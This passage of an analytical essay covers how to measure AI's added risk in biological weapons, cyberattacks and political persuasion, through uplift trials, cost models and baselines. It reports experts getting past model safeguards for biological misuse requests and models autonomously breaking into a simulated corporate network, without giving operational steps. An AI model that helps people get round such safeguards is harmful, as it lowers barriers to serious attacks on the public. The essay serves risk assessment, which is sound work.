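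Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers, and a lone attacker probably wouldn't. The Active Site control group is better evidence because its members had neither a teacher nor AI. More than half of them succeeded in growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. A 2024 Anthropic pilot, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks, found no sign that AI helped, but everybody did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Both results support Jia and colleagues on basic skills.

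The results on the harder tasks give the sceptics more support. Fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus, and very few completed every task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some manual skills better from a demonstration than from text. But in the reanalysis, many of the failures in assembling DNA began with a wrong plan, which weakens the sceptics' case.

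The more useful part of Jia and colleagues' argument is that it measures tacit knowledge by the weeks or months of practice needed to acquire it. An assessor who accepts this has to ask how many would-be attackers would practise for that long, and whether AI shortens the time. Treating tacit knowledge as an insurmountable barrier would instead lead the assessor to conclude that AI advice makes no difference to a novice. The trial's eight weeks are near the bottom of the range that Jia and colleagues give for learning to carry out a whole procedure, so it provides little evidence of what its participants could have done in a year.

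### Trials that measure something else

Other trials have reported much larger effects. They all used the internet as the baseline, but most measured work on a computer or on paper.

| Study | Baseline | Participants | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Internet without AI | 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2%, against 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Internet without AI | 10 novices | Completing a three-day laboratory task at the first attempt | 3 of 5 people, against 1 of 5 |
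| Zhang and colleagues | Internet without AI | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet alone | Non-experts | Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds |
| Anthropic | Basic internet resources | Groups of 8–10 | Average score for a written plan | 63%, against 25% (2.53 times) |

In the small laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and gave half of them OpenAI's o1. With groups of five, chance alone would produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the one observed about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck. After a second attempt, four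 of the five AI users had finished. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the control group, which imply that either two or three had finished.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should prioritize rich description over statistical significance. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, divided into segments so that a person who fails at one can still try the next. Observation revealed things that a success rate would miss. For example, the output of an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. But description alone can't show how much a model adds, and the low completion rates in the Active Site trial show how a very hard task can weaken the statistics.

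In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had results on four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which favors the novices in the comparison. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked on programming tasks.

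The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of the models. They might not have known which answer to trust or what to ask next. Part of the gap between a model's test scores and its usefulness to a beginner therefore appears even in tasks without hands-on laboratory work. Novices could also gain more from the same models as they learn to use them.

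The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures something between answering questions and doing experiments. Non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with or without AI, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Nearly fivefold odds do not mean that nearly five times as many people succeeded. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

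$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If 10% of people succeed with only the internet, 4.7 times the odds means about 34% succeed with AI, which is 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeed with only the internet, the same increase in odds means about 82% succeed with AI, which is 1.6 times as many, but the percentage-point rise is larger, at 32 points compared with 24. An assessor therefore needs the control group's success rate to work out how much AI raised the success rate.

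The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier users did no better at growing cells. Neither pattern is strong evidence about cause, because participants chose how much to use the AI. A keen participant might both ask more questions and work harder in the laboratory.

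Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write their plans, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded them. People using Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, compared with 25% for people with basic internet resources. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 raised the average to 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

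Anthropic regarded an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and an uplift of five times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but the company judged it too close to rule out danger. No result in this trial could have reached the upper threshold, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's 25%. The ratio is also very sensitive to that 25%, which had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control average were 38%, the 63% scored with Opus 4 would be an uplift of 1.7 times, well within the acceptable range, but if it were 12%, the uplift would be 5.3 times, above the threshold for significant additional risk.

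Every participant also made at least one critical error. If Anthropic had counted only plans without such an error, both groups would have scored zero and it would have found no uplift. In the Active Site trial too, there was a gain in partial progress but not in complete success.

These results are consistent with each other. AI seems to help novices most with tasks on a screen, as Chan and colleagues also conclude, and the benefit shrinks when they have to do the physical work. Planning tests are still relevant, because many people in the Active Site trial failed because of a bad plan. The tests can give a reasonable early warning that planning is becoming less of an obstacle.

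### Evidence from 2026 models

Most of the models in these trials are now more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were still at work. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial takes months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author sees finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running such trials about twice a year, with several models at once, to check the faster tests that companies run on each release. This would work for models that a company can still restrict after release, but would help less with open-weight models.

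Evidence on newer models comes mainly from planning exercises, expert judgment and tests of the model alone. In April 2026, Anthropic listed two more uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that card, reports that average scores for writing a virology protocol ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the best-performing group with AI. The ratio is again about 2.5, but the task was different from the one in 2025, so the similar ratio doesn't show that AI had stopped improving. Plans written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

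In the autumn, Reflection AI published its small trial of Beam, in which both groups had a median score of zero. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's newest model can predict the results of experiments, invent computational methods and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests measure what the model can do by itself. We can't assume that a novice using the model would do as well, given Zhang and colleagues' results, or that success in a simulation carries over to a real laboratory, given the Active Site trial.

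Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would be more informative than running another planning test. The 2025 trial measured how well novices do with the internet alone, which had been a major point of disagreement. A new trial with the same tasks and recruitment could use both of the earlier groups as baselines.

### Money, materials and trained people

These trials focus on skill and success, with very little attention to money. Active Site supplied the laboratory and paid its participants by the hour, so nobody had to decide whether another attempt was worth the expense. A novice working outside the trial would have to pay for failed attempts. The AI group needed fewer attempts to grow cells, and researchers could use a price list to convert that difference into dollars saved. The saving might determine whether an attacker with a small budget can afford a second attempt.

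Access to materials is harder to study. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and Anthropic's trial tested acquisition only on paper. Anthropic argues that cheaper supplies and standard kits have made materials less of a bottleneck, but that is a claim about the baseline and doesn't show what AI adds. A realistic trial would have to send people to suppliers under false pretences, which may be reason enough not to run one. Assessors could instead test suppliers' checks directly, with the suppliers' cooperation.

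Access to the AI itself is easier to measure. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. The UK institute timed its own experts trying to get past the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. They took ten minutes to find a method that worked across many biological misuse requests on the first system, and more than seven hours on the second. These times can be used directly in the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, which treats safeguards as extra time. A novice would probably need much longer than an expert, though.

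The largest gap is in studies of people who already have training, for whom even a modest saving could matter. The METR post describes such studies as feasible but substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

The existing evidence on trained people is mostly opinion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from zero to four, where two means that it "saves expert meaningful time". The biologists' median rating was two. Among three chemistry experts, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise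 could not test their view.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI research in which researchers spent eight hours making a computer program run faster, with either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Biologists could run the same kind of test with a harmless research problem and measure the time saved in hours instead of points on a rating scale.

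Assessments of biological misuse would have to include laboratory work as well as desk work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Suppose a trained team's project takes ten months, AI makes the desk work 1.8 times as fast, and the laboratory work takes as long as before. If desk work makes up 30% of the project, the team finishes about six weeks (13%) sooner. If it makes up 70%, the team finishes about three months sooner.

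## Assessing cyberattacks: labour, time and number of targets

Cost matters more in assessments of cyberattacks than in those of biological weapons, because criminals attack computers constantly and many do it for a living, so they have to make a profit. Somebody who wants to start a pandemic needs to succeed only once and may not care what it costs. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* puts the yearly takings from ransomware alone (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) at over $1 billion.

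An assessor can also use existing prices to estimate the baseline, which is what an attack would have cost with skilled people and ordinary software. Companies pay professionals to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, criminals sell each other stolen passwords, and attackers had automated tools long before they had language models. The same estimate is much harder to make for a biological weapon.

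The cost of labour has protected a lot of small targets. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, it pays only when the attacker can expect to collect more than

$$v = \frac{c}{p}$$

from a successful attack. Say an attempt takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and one in 20 succeeds. A victim then has to be worth more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, any victim worth more than $1,000 will do. A dental practice with $20,000 in the bank was not worth attacking before and now it is, although the method of attack is the same. An assessor who looked only at the original, richer victims would report a 99% saving and miss the dentist.

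### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose measuring the cost of cyberattacks much as economists measure inflation, by pricing the same basket of goods every month. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot.

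To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past break-ins. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks that overload a website. They picked types that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion is sensible for an early warning, but it means the basket would exaggerate how much AI lowers the cost of the average attack.

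The researchers divided attacks into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final aim, and looked for the expensive ones. Ten security specialists at Google estimated the cost of repeating thirteen damaging attacks, such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each stage, they estimated the days of work that a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI, plus direct expenses such as hardware. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

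Preparing the means of attack, such as malicious software, was the most common bottleneck. It took 36% of the resources on average, or about $207,000. Gathering information came next, at 19% and about $45,000. With so few cases, a single one can change an average a lot. The final stage averaged $525,000, but $16,500 excluding the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

These shares limit how much a model can save. A model that did the preparation and information-gathering for free would cut the average cost of an attack by about 55%, so the same budget would pay for slightly more than twice as many attacks. This assumes the attacker prepares separately for each attack. If the same software works on many targets, preparing it is a one-off set-up cost, like the fake bank's website, and the cost of reaching one more target depends on the other stages.

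The estimated savings also depend on the salary assumed for the attacker. At $500,000 a year, or roughly $2,000 per working day, an attack that needs 100 days of work and $20,000 of equipment costs $220,000, and a model that halves the work saves 45%. For a criminal whose time is worth a tenth as much, the attack costs $40,000 and the same model saves 25%. A Google salary is fine for comparing one labour-intensive stage with another, but it would overstate the savings for most criminals.

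### Success rates in place of costs

Under the DeepMind framework, assessors would run realistic tests of how far AI lowers the cost at each bottleneck. They would measure how long the AI takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. They would then combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

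However, Rodriguez and colleagues report their test results as success rates. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking exercises, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on exercises about avoiding detection and 6% on those about exploiting security holes.

Those scores are now out of date, and success rates were never a good substitute for costs. A model that solves one exercise in ten can save an attacker a great deal if each attempt costs a few cents and it is obvious when one has worked. If a free tool already does the job, even a model that solves nine in ten saves the attacker nothing.

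The researchers concluded that the AI of the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities. The exercises support the conclusion about breakthrough abilities, at least for one model, but they were pass-or-fail and so didn't measure speed or scale. The evidence on speed and scale comes mostly from records of what attackers had been using AI for, such as researching targets and writing more convincing emails.

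### Nine attacks and three kinds of uplift

Murray and colleagues estimated separately how AI affects the speed, scale and success of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In their baseline, attackers either have no AI or have AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. They compare this with a scenario in which every attacker makes full use of the best models of late 2025 and no safeguard hinders them.

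In the notation of the four-number product, their measures of volume and success are

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N_1 a_1}{N_0 a_0}, \qquad \text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Multiplying these by the change in harm per success gives the change in total risk. Target uplift, the ability to attack bigger victims, has no formula. Murray and colleagues instead modelled ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and looked at whether attackers moved towards the larger targets.

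They used logarithms to divide the credit among factors that multiply each other. If AI quadruples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success, risk rises eightfold. The number of attackers gets two thirds of the credit and the success rate one third, because quadrupling is the same as doubling twice.

The table shows what the models suggest for five of the nine scenarios with the AI of 2025.

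| Scenario | Volume | Chance of success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing by amateurs | Among the largest rises | Higher | Largest rise of the nine |
| Data theft using bought passwords | Among the largest rises | No improvement | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | More attackers | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | Little change in attackers | Higher | Lower |
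| Espionage by the most capable states | Lower | No improvement | Lower |

The estimated risk of data theft rose mainly because there were more attempts. A test of whether AI makes each theft more likely to succeed would have found no effect. Much of the increase in attempts probably comes from additional attackers, because the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest factor in any of the nine scenarios. The language models that stood in for experts predicted that attackers who stepped up their activity would run short of infrastructure and attract police attention.

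The volume and success of phishing both rose. The simulated experts pointed out that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients.

For large companies, AI made ransomware attacks more likely to succeed, but the estimated risk still fell. The main reason appears to be lower harm per successful attack, since the simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools would reduce the ransoms attackers collected. As with espionage, part of the fall is probably an artefact of how the language models handled uncertainty. In the baseline, a few enormous payments could raise the average, but the language models often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range. If 95 ransoms out of 100 are $1 million and five are $40 million, the average is $2.95 million. Without the five large ones, the average is $1 million, although the typical ransom hasn't changed.

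Evidence of target uplift can depend on whether the assessor counts attackers or successful attacks. For ransomware, both increased mainly against small companies, which suggests that AI did not help gangs move to bigger victims. For infrastructure, more attackers turned to large facilities, especially with a future AI that could solve every benchmark task, but successful attacks still increased more against small ones.

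Assessors need to define "attempt". Criminals who steal passwords to sell may send thousands of emails in one campaign. A model that doubles the length of their mailing list raises the harm per success if an attempt is a whole campaign, but doubles the number of attempts if an attempt is an attack on a single recipient. Total harm is the same under either definition as long as the assessor uses one consistently, but the two would lead to opposite claims about whether AI increases the volume of attacks.

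These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Assuming that every attacker has unrestricted use of the best AI raises them, while using language models to simulate experts probably lowered them. Human experts also assessed one scenario, ransomware against small companies. There, the models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the humans' figure for the rise in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. Language models therefore seem least reliable on volume, which is where the effect of cheaper attacks would appear.

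### What an attacker can spend on computing

Most tests of AI models limit how much computing the model can use. The DeepMind researchers, for example, allowed Gemini 30 commands per exercise. A real attacker can pay for more. Wei, a doctoral student at Princeton, describes a study which found that an attacker could use eight hours on a high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, to raise an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the unimproved agent.

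The study tried several ways of spending the money, such as repeating failed attempts, giving the agent more steps, and training it further on its own successes. Revising the agent's instructions after each failure showed the most potential. This kind of improvement suits hacking because the attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

Retrying helps some attackers more than others. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

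$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^k$$

which comes to 65% for ten attempts. This is valuable to a spy who wants one particular document. A thief who will rob anybody gains nothing, because ten attempts on one company and one attempt on each of ten companies both produce one success on average. For the thief, computing helps only if it improves the agent, so that each attempt is more likely to work or costs less.

Retrying also works less well if failures have consequences. The Princeton researchers found that the potential for improvement varied a lot depending on whether earlier actions leave a trace in the environment. An agent in an exercise can start again from a clean copy, but a failed attempt on a real network may alert somebody.

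A figure like the 40% measures how much a test can understate a model's ability, not the model's marginal risk, because attackers can also spend $36 on improving an older model. If a new model solves 30% of some exercises and the old one solves 20%, the uplift is ten percentage points. Improving both by 40% raises their scores to 42% and 28%, and the uplift to 14 points. An assessor who improved only the new model would report 22 points. The simplest remedy is to publish a curve for each model showing its success rate at different levels of spending, as the Princeton researchers did for their agent.

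### The price of a human tester

By late 2026, the computing needed for an entire break-in was cheap compared with skilled labour. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated corporate network the institute has built. It has stronger security controls than the network that a model first completed in April, and the institute did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

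At the salary in the DeepMind survey, $50 buys about 12 minutes of a specialist's time. Even at $50,000 a year, it buys only two hours. Few people, if any, could break into a well-secured company network in two hours, so the model was almost certainly cheaper than a person for this task.

The saving in a real attack would be smaller. The $50 covers only computing for the fastest run. As Thesis9 points out, no security team was watching the network, an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off. An attacker using the public version would have to get past the safeguards, which takes time and may not work. Breaking in is also only part of most cybercrimes. A ransomware gang still has to negotiate with the victim and launder the money.

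An assessor should also base the human comparison on what it costs to hire someone willing to break the law, or on the value of the criminal's own time. A professional tester's fee covers agreeing the terms with the client, avoiding damage and writing a report, none of which a criminal needs, and a criminal can't simply hire a reputable testing firm. That fee is a better baseline for measuring what the same model saves defenders.

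### Familiar attacks in larger numbers

Real attacks also changed in the autumn of 2026. In November, Britain's government agency for computer security, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers' use of AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the agency had seen a "marked" rise in fast, cheap attacks using AI agents in several sectors. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the rise began in September. The NCSC found that agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run in large numbers. It attributed the low cost largely to widely available attack software, which attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to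 closed ones.

However, the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. An assessment that counted only new capabilities would therefore conclude that these agents added no risk.

A hypothetical example shows how wrong that could be. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. That makes 40 successful attacks and $2 million of damage. With AI agents, each group can make 100 attempts for the same money. The NCSC says the agents are noisy and easy to detect, so suppose the success rate falls to 1%. That makes 100 successful attacks and $5 million of damage. The marginal risk is $3 million, even though nobody can do anything new and each attempt is half as likely to work.

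Making more attempts can raise an attacker's chance of breaching a particular target even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. If attempts are independent, a person who gives up after five attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, gets in about 10% of the time. An AI agent that makes 50 attempts with a 1% chance each gets in about 39% of the time. An assessor who reported only the success rate per attempt would wrongly conclude that AI had made the attacker less effective.

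The NCSC's observations don't show how large the marginal risk was. A rise in AI-assisted attacks may partly reflect criminals switching tools. If the total stayed at 1,000 attacks a month but 400 of them now used AI, AI-assisted attacks would have risen from zero to 400 without any increase in the total. Noisy attacks are also more likely to be noticed. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been fixing flaws at a record rate since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The later reports of a marked rise are good evidence that something changed, but an assessor would need counts of all attacks, with and without AI, to estimate how much AI added.

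DeepMind's 2025 conclusion that AI gave attackers more speed and scale but no breakthroughs still fits what the NCSC saw attackers do. In 2025, the NCSC predicted that AI would make parts of break-ins more effective and efficient, and threats more frequent and intense. In its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Even when AI models reached real systems during companies' security evaluations in summer 2026, they mostly got in by basic methods.

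It looks out of date as a verdict on what the models can do. Human experts could already break into well-secured networks, so the Zero Energy result is not a new kind of attack. But a model that does the whole job without help would make such attacks newly possible for an amateur who could get around its safeguards. The result also adds to the doubts about the 2024 verdict on automated searches for security holes. In December, the NCSC called the change *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. Attackers may not have caught up with the best models yet, particularly if they rely on open ones.

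The 2025 estimates may also have underweighted the number of attempts each attacker makes. The simulated experts expected a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest to limit attackers, but the NCSC describes agents that are cheap to run at scale. If agents stay this cheap, AI could come to raise the risk from ordinary cybercrime mainly by increasing the number of attempts.

### Whether to count what defenders save

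Defenders can use the same models to find and fix security holes before attackers exploit them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

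The sum should include attacks that defenders prevent in this way, because releasing a model makes it available to defenders too. Using the same baseline for attackers and defenders is difficult. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on either side | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Existing AI on both sides | 15,000 | 0.7% | 105 |
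| New model on both sides | 20,000 | 0.6% | 120 |
| New model for attackers, no AI for defenders | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |

An assessor who ignored defenders would say that the new model adds 100 successful attacks compared with a world without AI. Counting the defenders' use of AI reduces that to 20, and comparing the new model with existing AI reduces it to 15. But an assessor could also choose a baseline in which attackers have existing AI (15,000 attempts) and defenders have no AI (a 1% success rate). That baseline has 150 successful attacks, so the new model appears to prevent 30. A developer could make this mistake innocently by taking the attack figures from one study and the defence figures from another.

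Murray and colleagues left improved defences out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* partly supports this, warning that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though there is still much they can do. One likely reason is that a criminal loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's server, whereas a company has to be careful about letting an agent change its own systems. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. An assessor should therefore use the success rate defenders are likely to reach by a given date, and show how the answer changes if they take longer to reach it.

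An assessment of harm from attacks should leave out the money that an AI model saves defenders. If a company used to pay $20,000 for a security test and can now get an equally good one from an AI for $50, it saves $19,950, but its network is no safer. The network becomes safer only if the company tests more often or spends the savings on fixing what it finds. But if the assessment also counts what victims spend on extra protection because of the model, it has to subtract what the model saves them on protection.

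A stronger objection to subtracting the defenders' gains is that they may go to different people from those who suffer the extra successful attacks. Return to the case where both sides have the new model, and suppose that half of all attempts target large companies and half target small ones. The large companies use AI to cut the success rate against them from 1% to 0.2%, while the small ones change nothing. Successful attacks fall from 50 to 20 on large companies but double from 50 to 100 on small ones, so the total rises by only 20. The NCSC says that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but that does not help a business with nobody to carry it out. An assessor should therefore report the change for each group of victims as well as the total.

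## Assessing political persuasion: cost per changed mind, reach and strength

Political persuasion takes two steps. Voters have to receive a message, which requires their attention, before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took this division from the political scientist John Zaller and used it to assess AI chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

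If a campaign goes out to $M$ people, a share $r$ of them receives the message, and it wins over a share $e$ of those, then

$$\text{minds changed} = M \times r \times e$$

The first two numbers give the campaign's reach and the third gives its strength. If the campaign pays $c$ for each person who receives the message, then

$$\text{cost per changed mind} = \frac{c}{e}$$

If one person in 1,000 reads an essay and it convinces one reader in ten, it changes one mind per 10,000 people. An advertisement that half of those people watch changes ten minds, even if it convinces only one viewer in 500.

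Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only its strength. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that this research usually relies on enforced exposure, so participants see the message whether or not they would have chosen to.

Whether persuasion does harm depends on who is paying for it and whether their message is true. Changing people's minds isn't harmful in itself, since charities, health services and honest candidates also do it.

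### What the propagandist would otherwise have done

Researchers have compared AI with no message, a message written by a person, a campaign advertisement, and a skilled human persuader. Sending no message is the right baseline for somebody who would otherwise have stayed silent. An advertisement is a suitable baseline for a campaign that will spend its budget anyway, and a skilled persuader is suitable when an assessor wants to know whether AI can replace people who are hard to hire.

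Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. In August 2025, they tested four AI models on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. Compared with an unrelated video, a chat with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a short video of a person making the case raised it by 13.5. The uplift from the chat is therefore 20.3 points for a propagandist who would otherwise have said nothing, but 6.8 points for one who would otherwise have shown the persuasive video.

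Earlier comparisons with human writers found smaller differences. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that AI-written messages moved support by about two to four points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as messages by ordinary people. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 beat political consultants and other experts in one experiment, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than laypeople in another. They thought the models of the time could have their greatest effect by producing text of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply. If they were right, assessments of those models should have focused on the cost of writing.

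### The price of a propaganda post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a propagandist could save on writing. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, or about 44 cents a post on average. A language model could write a post for about a cent, but a person would have to review its output and discard the unusable posts.

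Suppose a person can check posts $\alpha$ times as fast as they can write them, and a share $p$ of the model's posts is usable. Ignoring the small cost of running the model,

$$\frac{\text{cost with the model}}{\text{cost without it}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha p}$$

A propagandist who can check four model-written posts in the time it takes to write one breaks even when one post in four is usable. Musser didn't know how fast propagandists could check posts, so he tried speeds from two to ten times as fast as writing. On average, 25% of a model's posts had to be usable before it saved money, with a range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, the propagandist would save about two thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over ten million posts. Accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had already posted more than ten million times on Twitter.

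Reliability is no longer much of an obstacle. In the August 2025 experiment, the chatbots complied with the persuasion task in every conversation and wrote their replies in real time.

These savings apply only to writing, and Musser, like Kapoor and colleagues, noted that running fake accounts can cost more than writing does. If writing makes up a fifth of an operation's budget, a two-thirds saving on it cuts the total by 13%. If distribution limits how many people the operation reaches, it gains no readers even when the text is free.

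Cheap text could still help with distribution, because a model can word every post differently. Human propagandists often paste the same wording into many posts, which makes their accounts easier to spot. Accounts with varied posts may last longer. An assessor who looked only at the price per post would miss this advantage.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues did include the cost of reaching people. They first ran two experiments, with 10,417 participants in total, to measure strength.

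In the first, some people discussed the college-fees question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher talked about excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about five points of that increase remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

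A three-minute video is much longer than most political advertisements, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered three issues: college fees, which restrooms transgender people may use, and opposition to a $15 minimum wage. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements persuaded almost exactly the same share of people. On a finer five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better.

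The researchers then worked out what it would cost to reach people outside an experiment. For the chatbot, they looked at three ways of finding people to talk to it:

- They spent $199.74 on social media advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. Including five cents of computing, each cost $3.68.
- They ran similar advertisements that offered $1 for a conversation. This led to 102 conversations at $2.64 each.
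- They estimated that a conversation would cost $2.39 on Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in surveys.

They assumed that each conversation would have the same five-point lasting effect as in the experiment. Dividing the three costs by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

For advertisements, Chen and colleagues used the price of YouTube videos that viewers can't skip, which campaign professionals put at $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents a view, in the 2024 election season. People watch more carefully in an experiment than when they are waiting for another video to start, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the laboratory effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers chose 1%, which reduces the five-point effect to 0.05 points and brings the cost to $100 per persuaded voter.

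They concluded that chatbots were potentially cheaper but advertisements were much easier to scale. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports the policy about a month later. Some of those people won't vote, and others will vote on different issues, so the cost per vote gained would be higher for both methods.

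### The same sum with a different discount

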